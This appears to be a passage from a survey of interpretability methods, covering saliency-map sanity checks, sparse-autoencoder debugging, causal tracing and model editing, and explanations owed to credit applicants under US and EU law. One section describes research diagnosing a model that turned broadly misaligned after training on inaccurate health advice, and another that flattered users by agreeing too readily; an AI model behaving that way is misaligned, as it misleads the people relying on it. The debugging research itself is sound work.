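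Orgad and colleagues also think that usefulness is evidence of truth, since a finding that leads to a successful application is more likely to describe the model than to be an artefact of the analysis. The random heatmaps weaken that argument for applications that help people make decisions, because the improvement can come from the people themselves. The argument is more convincing for direct changes to a model. If a researcher predicts that changing one component will swap two items in a list and leave everything else alone, and it does, there are few ways to explain her success other than that she was right about the component.

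Some researchers reject the emphasis on action. David Bau, who studies the internals of neural networks, defends work driven by curiosity, arguing that nobody can know in advance which discoveries will prove useful. Orgad and colleagues reply that they don't expect every project to have an immediate use and only want the field to keep track of which insights have been put to use.

Their list is less clear about how the criteria combine. They mention mechanistic faithfulness only for work that changes a model's output. For a doctor deciding whether to trust a prediction, they ask whether the explanation is understandable, stable and helpful, but an explanation could be all three and still misdescribe the model. For policy, they measure success by what regulators and safety teams become able to do. They hope, for example, that regulators will be able to verify that a model contains no dangerous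 mechanism, a problem they describe as largely unsolved even for models with public weights. An explanation that was legible and easy to produce but wrong about the mechanism would be worse than useless for that purpose, so mechanistic faithfulness seems at least as necessary there as for steering.

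## Debugging and repairing a model

Of the 34 researchers and practitioners Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed, 52.9% gave debugging as a goal of their explanations. A developer who is debugging wants to know what to change in a model that makes mistakes. The explanation has to depend on the model, because one that looks the same for a working model and a broken one can't help her tell them apart. It also has to point to the cause of the error, since that is what she will try to fix.

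A developer debugging a model can tolerate false leads as long as they are easy to test. Missing the real cause is usually worse. Shanklin and colleagues observe that an unfaithful explanation can obscure where an error comes from. If that happens, nothing prompts the developer to look in the right place, and the fault may remain in the finished model.

### Explanations that ignore the model

Attributions for image models usually take the form of saliency maps, which are meant to highlight the pixels that mattered most. People often judged these maps by eye, for example by checking that a map highlighted the bird in a picture of a bird. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) showed that this is a poor test, because an edge detector, which traces outlines without using any model, produces pictures very similar to those of some popular saliency methods.

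"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" proposed two checks. In the first, the tester replaces a network's trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output downwards, and compares the saliency maps before and after. In the second, the tester shuffles the labels of the training images and trains a new model until it has memorised over 95% of the shuffled labels. This model classifies new images no better than chance, so its maps should differ from those of a model trained on the correct labels.

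Plain gradients and GradCAM, which works from the last convolutional layer of an image network, passed both checks. Guided Backprop, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, produced almost the same map however many layers were random. Integrated Gradients maps still showed the outline of the bird after much of the network was random, because the method multiplies the gradient by the image. But the signs of the scores were scrambled almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, which a developer looking at the map could easily miss.

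Every explanation method ignores some changes to the model or its data, and Adebayo and colleagues conclude that a user should reject a method that ignores changes relevant to the task. Passing a check for sensitivity to such changes is much weaker evidence than failing one, because a saliency map can change with the model's weights and still misrepresent what they do.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, a 2021 reply, argues that the results depend on the images. It used pictures that contained two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and models trained to label only one of them. On these pictures, Guided Backprop and plain gradients both passed the check. This is a fair defence of Guided Backprop, but it doesn't help a developer whose images each contain one object. She should run the check on the kind of images she has.

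### Models broken on purpose

An explanation method whose output changes with the model may still not reveal what is wrong with the model. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) introduced four known bugs into image classifiers and examined the resulting explanations from 15 attribution methods.

| Bug | How the researchers created it | What the attributions showed |
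|---|---|---|
| Misleading background | Put every bird against sky and every dog against bamboo | Most methods highlighted the background |
| Wrong labels | Flipped 10% of the training labels | An image got nearly the same map whether its label was right or wrong |
| Lost weights | Replaced trained weights with random ones, from the top layer down | Guided Backprop and several related methods barely changed |
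| Unfamiliar inputs | Gave pictures of clothes to models trained on other things | Maps looked similar, but the ranking of pixels was mostly unrelated |

The model did have the first bug, since it could tell sky from bamboo 97% of the time in pictures with no animals. To measure whether the maps showed this, Adebayo and colleagues used an index of visual similarity on which 1 means identical. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70 against a reference map that marked only the background, and two scored below 0.1. All the methods scored at least 0.78 against a second reference map, which was more lenient because it used each method's own attribution for an empty background. In the test of wrong labels, the maps from the correctly and incorrectly labelled versions had a similarity of 0.73 to 0.99, so a developer would struggle to find mislabelled images this way.

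They then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells models for recognising animals. Participants saw dog pictures, the model's predictions and one of three kinds of attribution, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model. The median ratings for the three kinds were 4, 4 and 3 for a sound model and 2, 2 and 3 for the one that relied on the background. The model with wrong labels got 1, 2 and 1, but participants mostly rejected it because its predictions were visibly wrong.

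People were least decisive about the bug that the attributions revealed best. Most noticed that the attributions did not highlight what they expected, but some recommended the model anyway. Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge that the task may have encouraged people to rely on the predictions. Someone who can't judge the predictions might pay more attention to the attributions.

### Faults that nobody suspects

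The researchers knew to look at the background because they had put the birds there. A developer often doesn't know where to look. For example, she might receive a model that detects arthritis in knee X-rays by reading a hospital's tag in the corner of the image, and have no reason to suspect the tag. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) built models like this one by adding a tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to one class of images in sets of hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photographs.

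To confirm that a model had learned the shortcut, they added the signal to images that the model had not put in that class and counted how often it switched to the class. They called a model defective if it switched more than 85% of the time and normal if it switched less than 10% of the time for every signal.

On hand X-rays that contained the tag, the defective model's attributions scored 0.65 to 0.81 in similarity to a map that highlighted only the tag. The normal model didn't use the tag, but its attributions still scored 0.46 to 0.61. A developer who saw the tag highlighted could therefore easily suspect a normal model of using it. When the signal was a blurred background, none of the attribution methods worked reliably, even for someone who knew what to look for.

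They also compared the two models' attributions on X-rays with no tag, which is what a developer would probably have. For three of the four methods the similarity was 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak by the study's rule of thumb, so the explanations had changed with the model. But a developer has only the defective model and can't make this comparison, and a map of an image without a tag can't highlight the tag.

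In a study with 200 people, only some of whom were warned about possible shortcuts, participants again rated whether they would recommend a model. These are the median ratings for the defective one, where a lower number is better:

| Explanation | Not warned | Warned |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training examples | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 |

TCAV measures how much a prediction depends on a concept that the user names, such as stripes. It was the only method that led people to reject the model, and it did so only when they had been told what to suspect. SmoothGrad and TCAV made people who weren't warned slightly more cautious. They rated the model 3, compared with 4 for a normal model, but a 3 suggests indifference more than distrust.

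*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more optimistically that some explanations may reveal shortcuts the user doesn't know about. Both results could be right if the explanations contain a trace of the shortcut that people miss when they look at one model. But the experiments with people suggest that these methods are better at confirming a suspicion than at raising one, and a developer who never suspects the cause makes the more serious mistake.

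### Debugging language models

Recent work on language models has revived the 2018 checks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a study in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found "active" brain regions using standard analysis. The paper reports a similar result for BERT with entirely random weights. A probe trained on its activations for 300 sentences from film reviews could predict to some extent whether a review was positive, probably because even a random network passes on information about the words. The paper proposes also running every analysis on a randomised copy of the network and reporting only effects larger than those in the copy. For probes, this removed some false discoveries and made the remaining effects much smaller.

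Sparse autoencoders have the same problem. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained them on language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters and on randomised copies of those models. They then scored the features with a common automatic method, in which a language model describes a feature and then has to use the description to recognise text that activates it. In the larger models, features from the randomised copies scored about as well as features from the trained models.

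The features differed, however. In the random copies they tended to respond to one particular word or fragment, while in the trained models they became less tied to single words in later layers. So a developer should not take a good score as a sign that a feature reflects something the model learned, though the method may still have found some that do.

In a more encouraging example, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) of OpenAI, in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, studied a model that had been trained to give inaccurate health information and had started to behave badly on unrelated topics. They tried to find which of about two million features caused the bad answers. OpenAI's earlier method picked the features whose activity changed most after the training, but a feature can become more active without causing the bad answers.

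The new method estimates how much less likely an answer would become if a feature returned to its usual level. Let L be the model's loss on the answer, which rises as the answer becomes less likely. For a feature with direction d,

change in L ≈ −(g·d) × ((a − ā)·d)

where g is the gradient of the loss, a is the model's activations and ā is their average over many prompts. The first factor reflects how strongly the feature affects the answer, and the second how unusually active it is. The estimate is rough because it assumes that the gradient stays about the same as the feature changes. Dupre la Tour and Mossing calculated it for 35 pairs of good and bad answers to the same prompts, and kept the 100 features with the largest difference between the two.

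They tested each of the 100 features by strengthening or weakening it and having GPT-5 grade the new answers. The list contained more features that changed the behaviour than the earlier method's list did. One feature, associated with provocative and extreme language, ranked first both here and in a second model that agreed too readily with users. An approximate explanation can therefore still help with debugging. The formula only had to narrow two million candidates to 100, and the experiments then identified which of those changed the behaviour.

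Other leads are harder to test. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, argue that an explanation can support debugging only if an experiment could prove it wrong. They say that many features found inside language models affect several behaviours at once, have different effects on similar inputs, or compete with other features that seem to explain the same behaviour equally well. In one case they cite, a feature for refusing requests that was found in chat-formatted text did not carry over to ordinary web text. A repair that changed this feature might therefore work only in chats.

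### Finding a fact and changing it

Dupre la Tour and Mossing distinguish features that *did* cause an answer from features that *could* cause it most strongly. They use their method to look for the first kind and recommend the plain gradient for finding the second. The two kinds can be different features, so the best place to repair a model is not necessarily where the fault arose.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this assumption on facts. They used causal tracing, a method for finding which parts of a language model carry a fact. Given "The Space Needle is in the city of", a model might assign "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the model's representation of "The Space Needle" reduces that to 0.001. The researcher then runs the noisy version again but restores the original activations in a few layers, and sees how much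 of the probability comes back:

tracing effect = (p restored − p noisy) / (p original − p noisy)

If restoring some layers raised the probability to 0.46, their tracing effect would be about a half.

Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 28 layers. They also used ROME, which edits the weights of one layer so that the model gives a new, false answer. ROME's designers had used tracing to choose which layers to edit. If their reasoning was correct, edits should work best in the layers where tracing found the fact.

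Causal tracing effects did not predict how well ROME, a model-editing method, could edit a fact at a given layer. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between tracing effect and editing success was slightly negative (−0.13), and in most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. ROME could change many facts that appeared to be stored in layers it didn't edit.

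One weakness of these figures is that ROME succeeded more than 96% of the time on average in every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, which leaves little variation for tracing to predict. But they found similar results with four editing methods and several versions of the task, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. Tracing explained at most an extra 3.2% of the variation. It did best when they made the editing task resemble tracing, by adding the same noise to the input and training the model to give the true answer anyway.

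Some evidence suggests that tracing is unreliable for locating facts in a model. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the model's knowledge that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris with three differently worded sentences, and got a different layer each time (16, 12 and 20). But three sentences are a small sample, and a model could actually use different layers for different wordings.

Hase and colleagues think instead that tracing identifies the activations that carry a fact while the model processes a sentence, whereas an editor wants to know where a change would alter the answer. Since information builds up over many layers, a change in one layer may override what others contribute, so the layers that tracing identifies may not be the easiest ones to edit.

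*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) supports this reading. It tested two models that generate text by filling in blanks rather than writing from left to right. In LLaDA, the layers that tracing picked out were also the best to edit, with a correlation of 0.98. In Dream, the correlation was only 0.33, because edits worked well in many layers that tracing ranked low. Yet the tracing results in Dream matched those of two other methods for locating facts almost perfectly, so they were probably not just noise.

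Tracing seems to be reasonably faithful to the narrow claim that restoring certain activations restores the answer, but not to the claim people often took from it, that the model stores the fact only there. A developer who wants to make an edit is therefore better off trying several layers and measuring the results.

### What a successful fix proves

A successful edit doesn't prove that researchers found the right place in a model, though they often treat it as proof. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) shows how misleading such an edit can be, using a published method for making a language model more truthful. The method uses probes to find the 16 of the model's 1,024 attention heads (components that move information between words) where truthfulness is easiest to read, then pushes those heads' activations in a truthful direction. This worked much better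 than doing the same to 16 random heads, which looks like good evidence that the 16 were special.

Wang and Veitch then replaced the simple push with the best edit that training could find for a given set of heads. Editing the 16 chosen heads this way made the model about as truthful as retraining the whole model did, but editing random heads often worked just as well. They also tried editing 24 heads one at a time. Five of these heads were each enough on their own, and the probes had not ranked any of the five highly.

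Orgad and colleagues are right that a successful application can be evidence for a finding, but how strong the evidence is depends on how often the same effort would succeed elsewhere. This is why the comparison with random heads matters. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that she has found the faulty component, and that an edit there would work 95% of the time if she is right. If the edit would also work 90% of the time if she is wrong, a success raises her confidence only to about 51%. If it would work just 5% of the time if she is wrong, a success raises her confidence to 95%.

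How strongly a successful fix supports an explanation also depends on how the edit was chosen. The fix tests the explanation if the explanation predicted exactly which change would correct the error. If an optimiser searched for any change that would correct it, success mostly shows that the optimiser is good. A failed fix is also ambiguous, because the explanation may still be right. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that when a researcher disables one component, others sometimes compensate, so the behaviour can persist even if she correctly identified its usual cause.

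### A specification for debugging

A developer should test a debugging explanation against the model mainly on inputs where the model fails and similar inputs where it succeeds. An average over ordinary inputs can hide a mismatch on the failures, as it did for the circuits that reproduced GPT-2's right answers but not its errors. If she suspects that the model relies on a particular signal, she needs inputs with that signal added and removed. She should also run the explanation method on a randomised copy of the model, to check that the explanation reflects what the model learned.

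An explanation used to repair a model should show that removing a factor would also remove the error. If a factor is only known to be present when the model fails, or to let a probe predict failure, it is just a candidate cause. As with the missed payment and the postcode, the explanation should also name every cause that is enough on its own to produce the error, or the error will remain after the repair. Choosing where to edit the model requires separate evidence that a change there corrects the error and leaves other behaviour alone.

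How many false leads are acceptable depends on how long each one takes to test. When a test takes minutes, as with the OpenAI features, an explanation that puts the real cause eightieth on a list of 100 is good enough. When a test means retraining a large model for weeks, the real cause needs to be among the first two or three. The tolerance for omissions depends on how much harm the remaining fault could do, even when tests are quick.

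Finally, the developer should test the fix on failing inputs that she didn't use to find it, and compare it with an equally extensive fix that the explanation doesn't suggest. If the bird model fails because it relies on the sky, retraining it on birds with varied backgrounds should help. She has good reason to believe this explanation if that retraining lets the model recognise birds in front of bamboo, and retraining it on the same number of extra birds against the sky does not. If both work, she may still have a better model, but she hasn't learned why the old one failed, and she can vouch for the repair only on the kinds of input she tested.

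## Giving reasons and recourse to people affected by a decision

A person rejected by a model usually can't test an explanation on the model, as a developer can. She gets one letter, may act on it for months, and learns whether it was good advice only when she applies again.

Lenders in the United States have had to give reasons for refusing credit since Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1976. They list the principal reasons in a letter called an adverse action notice. Regulation B, which implements the act, governs what the notice must contain, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) is responsible for the regulation. The CFPB's *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022), guidance the agency has since withdrawn, cites court rulings and a Senate report to show what Congress wanted the notices to do. They were meant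 to discourage discrimination, because a lender who has to explain a refusal is less likely to refuse people for forbidden reasons, and to educate applicants, who could then improve their credit or correct a lender's mistake.

A lender's decision letter has to give the real grounds, help the applicant improve, and keep the lender honest. It must therefore explain accurately why the lender made the decision, even if the applicant can't change those reasons, and what would reverse it.

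An explanation meant to help people correct mistakes should include factors they can't change. An applicant can't lengthen her credit history by next month, but the lender may have the wrong date for her first account. If the lender's letter lists only things she can change, she has no reason to check that date.

Having to give reasons can deter a lender from using a forbidden ground only if the notice would reveal that ground, even when a legitimate ground was also enough for a refusal. Omitting a reason is therefore the most harmful error for deterrence, while pointing to the wrong change is the most harmful for an applicant who wants to improve. The lender also chooses how to generate the reasons and has an interest in how they look, which is a problem for audits too.

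### Which two reasons?

Shanklin and colleagues examine a procedure for writing these notices that researchers at Wells Fargo proposed and the bank later tried to patent. The procedure groups related inputs into factors that an applicant would recognise, such as credit history. It then uses the Shapley method to divide the gap between her score and an approved applicant's score among these factors, and the notice names the factors with the largest shares.

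For the applicant with four blemishes, the Shapley shares are 3 for the delinquency, 2.5 for the inquiries, and 2 each for short credit history and heavy credit use. A two-reason notice therefore names the delinquency and the inquiries. Yet correcting either omitted factor would lower her log-odds of default by 4, which divides the model's odds of default by about 55, while correcting the delinquency would divide them by about 20.

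Shanklin and colleagues show that choosing the largest shares amounts to a particular test of faithfulness. The tester swaps groups of the applicant's factors for the approved applicant's values and records how far the score falls each time. She then checks how closely those falls track the proportion of the notice's factors that she swapped:

Faith(N) = correlation, over groups D, of [ fall in score when D is swapped, share of N that lies in D ]

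Here N is the set of factors the notice names. Groups that swap one factor, or all but one, get the most weight. For this applicant, the correlation is 0.69 for the notice that names the delinquency and the inquiries, and 0.43 for the one that names short history and heavy use.

Other reasonable tests choose other notices. The table compares three candidates, and a higher number is better in every row.

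| Test | Delinquency and inquiries | Short history and heavy use | Delinquency and heavy use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average Shapley share | 2.75 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Average fall in score when she corrects one named factor alone | 2.75 | 4 | 3.5 |
| Fall in score when she corrects both named factors | 5.5 | 4 | 7 |

A different option comes out best in each row. The Shapley row suits someone who wants to know how much each factor contributed to the gap. The middle row suits an applicant who will fix one thing, and the last row suits an applicant who will fix both things listed in the letter.

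The case for the Shapley method is that it doesn't count the same effect twice. If both interacting factors got the full 4, the four contributions would add up to 13.5, but the whole gap is 9.5. Shanklin and colleagues accept this as a reason for the method only if "principal reasons" means the factors with the largest shares of responsibility for the gap. The regulation doesn't require that reading. They object to it because, if the lender had recorded her credit use wrongly, the notice would give her no reason to check it.

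They conclude that a lender who uses the Shapley ranking has to justify it by the purposes of the notice, because its mathematical properties alone can't justify it. They do not conclude that a notice should always rank factors by the effect of correcting each one alone. When either of two factors is enough for a penalty, as with the missed payment and the postcode, that ranking would score both factors zero and might leave the penalty out of the letter.

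A longer notice would help here. Regulation B sets no number of reasons, but the CFPB's official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, advises that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. Four would cover all of this applicant's blemishes, but not those of someone scored on fifty factors. Even a complete list wouldn't tell her that fixing her credit use would be enough by itself. The lender also doesn't have to say how or why a factor counted against her. It may write "length of residence" rather than "too short a period of residence". Reasons like this are accurate but not much use, since an applicant told only "number of accounts" can't tell whether she has too many or too few.

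### Compared with whom?

The shares also depend on the approved applicant used for comparison. Wells Fargo's researchers illustrated their procedure with a profile at the favourable 75th percentile of every input. They also discussed using the point on the model's decision boundary closest to the refused applicant.

This choice can matter more than the treatment of interactions. Our applicant's score is 9.5 above that of someone with no blemishes, and the cutoff is 6 above it. An applicant with only a delinquency and several inquiries scores 5.5, so the lender approves her, and it would also approve her if she had a short history as well. The Shapley shares for the refused applicant are different for each comparison:

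| Approved applicant used for comparison | Delinquency | Inquiries | Short history | Heavy use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No blemishes | 3 | 2.5 | 2 | 2 |
| Delinquency and inquiries | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Delinquency, inquiries and short history | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

If we compare against the second profile instead of the first, the same method produces the notice it had ruled out. If we compare against the third, it attributes the whole gap to heavy use, although a longer history would also have led to approval.

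Shanklin and colleagues favour comparing a refused applicant with a baseline near the approval threshold. The notice explains why the lender refused her rather than approving her, so the natural comparison is with the standard for approval. One of the two example methods in the official interpretation compares her with the average of applicants at or slightly above the passing score. An applicant who wants to improve also needs to know how she fell short of qualifying rather than how she differs from an excellent customer.

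These are good reasons, but they mostly serve the applicant who wants to improve. The delinquency added 3 to her score, but the notice omits it if the borderline applicant had one too. The notice would omit a suspicious factor in the same way. If the model penalises a postcode and the approved applicant lives there, the postcode gets a share of zero and is left out. A notice meant to deter discrimination needs a comparison with someone who lacks the factor that would worry an investigator.

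The official interpretation doesn't settle any of this. Its other example method compares the applicant with the average of all applicants. The interpretation also allows any method whose results are substantially similar to those of either example. Both examples assume that each factor has its own score, as on a traditional scorecard, where a long history earns a set number of points. But the 4 that short history and heavy use add only in combination belongs to neither factor until somebody decides how to divide it.

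### What American law requires now

The official interpretation is stricter about accuracy, requiring that the reasons "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender may cite only factors the system scored and may not leave out any that was a principal reason. The interpretation clearly puts faithfulness ahead of plausibility, since the lender has to give the actual reason, such as "age of automobile", even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan.

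Explaining a different system does not count either. Lenders often use a credit score from an outside agency, and another law requires them to disclose the key factors that lowered it. Under the CFPB interpretation, this disclosure does not satisfy the duty to give reasons for the refusal itself. If an applicant passes automatic scoring and a loan officer then turns her down, the reasons must come from the officer's review, even if the scoring system looked at the same facts.

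In 2022 the CFPB applied these rules to complex models. It concluded that lenders can't use a model so opaque that they are unable to give specific and accurate reasons, and that failing to understand their own model is no defence. An endnote added that attributions and similar tools only approximate the model, so the lender must be able to check the approximation, which may be impossible with less interpretable models. The CFPB's *Adverse action notification requirements* (2023) addressed lenders who tick a reason on the agency's sample form although it doesn't accurately describe the decision. The regulation's commentary on the forms prohibits this.

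The agency withdrew both documents on 12 May 2025, along with many others. In its notice in the Federal Register (2025), the government's official journal, it gave general reasons unrelated to credit models. It wanted to issue guidance only when doing so was necessary and would reduce the burden on companies. It was also cutting back enforcement, and it thought nobody had a strong claim to rely on guidance that was never binding. It added that the withdrawal was "not necessarily final".

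Lenders must still give accurate reasons, because that duty comes from the statute and the official interpretation rather than the withdrawn documents. Shanklin and colleagues, who rely on both sources, note that neither changed. Lenders did lose a plain statement of how the duty applies to machine learning, including the point about checking approximations. That point seems to follow from the accuracy requirement, since a lender who has not checked an attribution doesn't know whether the reasons drawn from it are accurate. But the CFPB also announced that it would limit its enforcement to what the law strictly requires, so a lender that sends careless notices probably runs less risk from the agency than it did in 2022. Other federal regulators and the states keep their own powers.

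A second change affects the purpose of deterrence. The CFPB published a rule on 22 April 2026 that took effect on 21 July (*Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*, 2026). According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, the rule removed the "effects test" from Regulation B and stated that the act does not recognise disparate-impact liability, which is liability for practices that harm a protected group without a legitimate business reason, whatever the lender intended. It also narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants and restricted special lending programmes for disadvantaged groups. It kept the duty to send notices and the ban on treating applicants differently because of race or sex.

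Shanklin and colleagues point out that notices mainly deter open discrimination of that last kind, so the rule does not affect their main purpose. But it does limit what an applicant can do with an accurate notice. If the letter names her postcode, and she can show that the penalty falls mostly on Black applicants, that is no longer enough for a claim under the act, on the agency's reading. Such a pattern would also be harder to find in lending to small businesses, because a separate rule of 1 May 2026 dropped the reasons for refusals from the data that lenders would have had to report.

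Courts may still undo the April rule. Two fair-housing nonprofits and two consultancies challenged it in Washington on 27 May, according to a summary by the law firm Orrick, *Fair lending groups sue CFPB over Reg B final rule* (2026). The National Urban League and an association of community development groups in Massachusetts filed another suit on 29 October, according to Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026), a press release from one of the organisations representing them. Neither source mentions a challenge to the rules on notices.

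### Stating what would have changed the decision

An applicant who wants to know what to change could ask for that directly, instead of trying to work it out from a list of reasons. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed counterfactual explanations for this purpose, which state how the application would have to differ to get a better result. They argued that such a statement could also help people understand and contest the decision, without anyone having to explain the model's internals, which most people could not follow and companies prefer to keep secret.

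To find such a statement, a computer searches for an altered application x′ that makes this quantity as small as possible:

λ·( f(x′) − y′ )² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the real application, f is the model, y′ is the output the applicant wants, and d is the distance between the real application and the altered one. The first term pushes the model's output towards y′, and the second keeps the changes small. Wachter and colleagues raise the weight λ until the output is close enough to y′. They divide each change by how much that feature typically varies between people, so that changes in income and in the number of cards are comparable.

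Unlike an attribution, a counterfactual is a definite claim that anyone with access to the model can check. The lender can enter the altered application and see whether the model approves it. Faithfulness on this one claim is close to a yes-or-no matter, so the lender has little excuse for getting it wrong.

However, people can easily read more into a counterfactual than it claims. In the kinked loan model, a higher income usually means a lower risk score, but the score rises between £25,000 and £35,000. Suppose the lender approves scores of 0 or below, and an applicant who earns £30,000 has a score of 2. The statement "at £53,000 you would have got the loan" is true, but she will probably also conclude that earning more helps, and a £3,000 raise would then increase her score to 2.3. The statement covers only an income of £53,000, so a lender that wants people to act on counterfactuals should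 also check the points between a person's current position and the target.

A decision usually has several counterfactuals. The applicant with four blemishes could reduce her credit use, wait for a longer history, or clear both the delinquency and the inquiries. The formula selects whichever change is smallest relative to how much people differ, but this doesn't measure the effort required. Paying down a card may take her three months, while a longer history takes years but no effort. Wachter and colleagues suggested offering more than one counterfactual, which is better than choosing for her.

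### Changing the form and changing a life

In *Algorithmic Recourse* (2021), Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera objected that a person, unlike a computer, can seldom change one entry on a form and leave the rest as they were. They argued that advice should recommend actions, and that working out the results of an action requires a causal model of the applicant's circumstances as well as the lender's model.

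Sometimes changing one feature also improves another, which makes the goal easier to reach. Suppose a lender adds an applicant's income to four times her savings, both in thousands of pounds, and approves totals of 100 or more. An applicant with an income of 40 and savings of 10 has a total of 80. If only her income changes, she needs an income of 60. But if she saves a quarter of any extra income over a year, each extra 1 of income adds 2 to her total, so an income of 50 is enough. A counterfactual that ignored the added savings would set the target at twice the raise she needs, and she might give up.

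Advice can be completely faithful to the model and still fail because it leaves out what happens when somebody follows it. The applicant with four blemishes would get her loan if she cut her credit use, since her score would fall to 5.5, below the cutoff of 6. But if she pays off her cards with a loan from another bank, that bank's credit check adds an inquiry to her record. If the inquiry adds 1 to her score, the lender refuses her again at 6.5.

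Karimi and colleagues therefore propose searching for the least demanding set of actions whose consequences, including the indirect ones, the model would approve. This is the right goal, but it is hard to achieve. In related work, they proved that nobody can guarantee that such advice will succeed without knowing the true causal equations, and lenders rarely know how a customer's savings respond to her income. In simple cases, a lender can get some of the benefit by naming the obvious side effects, such as the inquiry. In other cases, it can honestly present a counterfactual only as a description of what entries on the form the model would have approved.

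### Advice that goes out of date

A notice that gives the real grounds for a past decision stays true, but advice about the next application depends on the model used to assess that application. Lenders retrain their models as new repayment records arrive, and they move the approval cutoff when the economy changes.

Suppose the applicant cuts her credit use in the ordinary way, and her score under the old model is 5.5. Meanwhile the lender has retrained the model, which now adds 3.6 for a delinquency instead of 3. Her new score is 6.1, and the lender refuses her because of a factor that, according to the advice, she could leave alone.

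This problem is partly built into counterfactual explanations. They look for the smallest change that leads to approval, so they tend to land just past the approval threshold, where a slight shift in the model can reverse the decision. The lender could instead recommend a larger change. If she cleared the delinquency as well as cutting her credit use, her score would fall to 2.5, and she would still be approved after any modest retraining. But that requires more of her, and the extra effort is unnecessary if the model doesn't change.

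A lender can avoid this trade-off by promising to honour its advice for, say, a year. This shifts the risk of a model change from the applicant to the lender, who knows when retraining is due. If the lender won't promise, it should at least date the advice and warn the applicant that the standard may change. A more accurate explanation of the present model can't solve the problem, because the problem comes from later changes to the model.

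### Being accepted and being a better risk

Even advice that gets the applicant approved may not help her. Suppose she pays off her cards with money from her sister the day before the lender checks her record, gets the loan, and runs the cards up again. Paying off the cards made the model's estimate of her odds of default about 55 times lower, but her finances are the same as before, and she may be unable to repay the loan.

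A credit model may treat heavy credit use as a sign of risk because people who used a lot of credit defaulted more often. This association doesn't show that reducing credit use lowers the risk. It may do so for someone who was paying a lot of interest, but not for someone whose main problem is an unstable job. To tell an applicant how to be accepted, an explanation must be faithful to the model. Advice on becoming a safer borrower must instead be correct about household finances, which the model may not represent at all.

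The difference also matters to the lender. If many applicants learn to lower their credit use for a day, low use stops being a sign of safety, and the model will give it less weight when it is next retrained. The old advice will then stop working for later applicants. This is a common argument against detailed explanations, but it is weaker for factors that applicants can't change in a day, such as a steady repayment record. A lender could also point applicants first to the changes that actually reduce the risk.

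That doesn't justify withholding the other reasons. An applicant whose risk the model overestimates has nothing to improve, but she still needs to know how to be accepted. If a lender gave her only advice on improving her finances, it would be hiding the grounds of its decision, much like the letter that cites a short savings record when the model penalized the applicant's postcode.

### What European law requires

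European law has come closer to requiring counterfactuals. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a person subject to an automated decision can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) interpreted this phrase in case C-203/22 on 27 February 2025.

The CJEU's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) describes how an operator refused a customer, CK, a phone contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Her credit score was in fact good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a commentary on the case. Dun & Bradstreet Austria told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". An Austrian court found in 2019 that this was not enough for her to understand how the company had arrived at her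 score. The city of Vienna then declined to enforce the ruling, although the company had given her no further information.

The court that heard her next challenge appointed an expert to say what the company had to disclose. The expert listed the personal data the company had used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to CK for each factor, and the ranges within which people get the same value. The company would also have to supply a list of scores the same formula had produced in the six months before and the six months after hers, so that she could check the answer.

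According to the CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a company that automatically assesses a person's credit must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" so that she can understand which of her data it used and how, and can challenge the decision. It might be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have led to a different result. Simply handing over an algorithm is not a concise and intelligible explanation.

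The words "actually applied" make this a requirement of faithfulness, and the suggestion about different data is effectively a request for a counterfactual. The formula and year of scores on the expert's list would let a specialist check the company's account, but few customers could use them, and the scores are other people's data. Under the judgment, a company that claims the information contains trade secrets or other people's data must give it to the regulator or the court, which then decides how much the customer may see. National law may not automatically deny access whenever a trade secret is involved. The customer can therefore get a short explanation, while someone with more expertise examines the full one only if there is a dispute.

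The court did not specify how accurate a counterfactual must be, and it did not require the company to honor it when the customer applies again. A company could truthfully report that CK would have got her contract if she had lived at a different address. This explanation would help her contest the decision but would be useless as advice.

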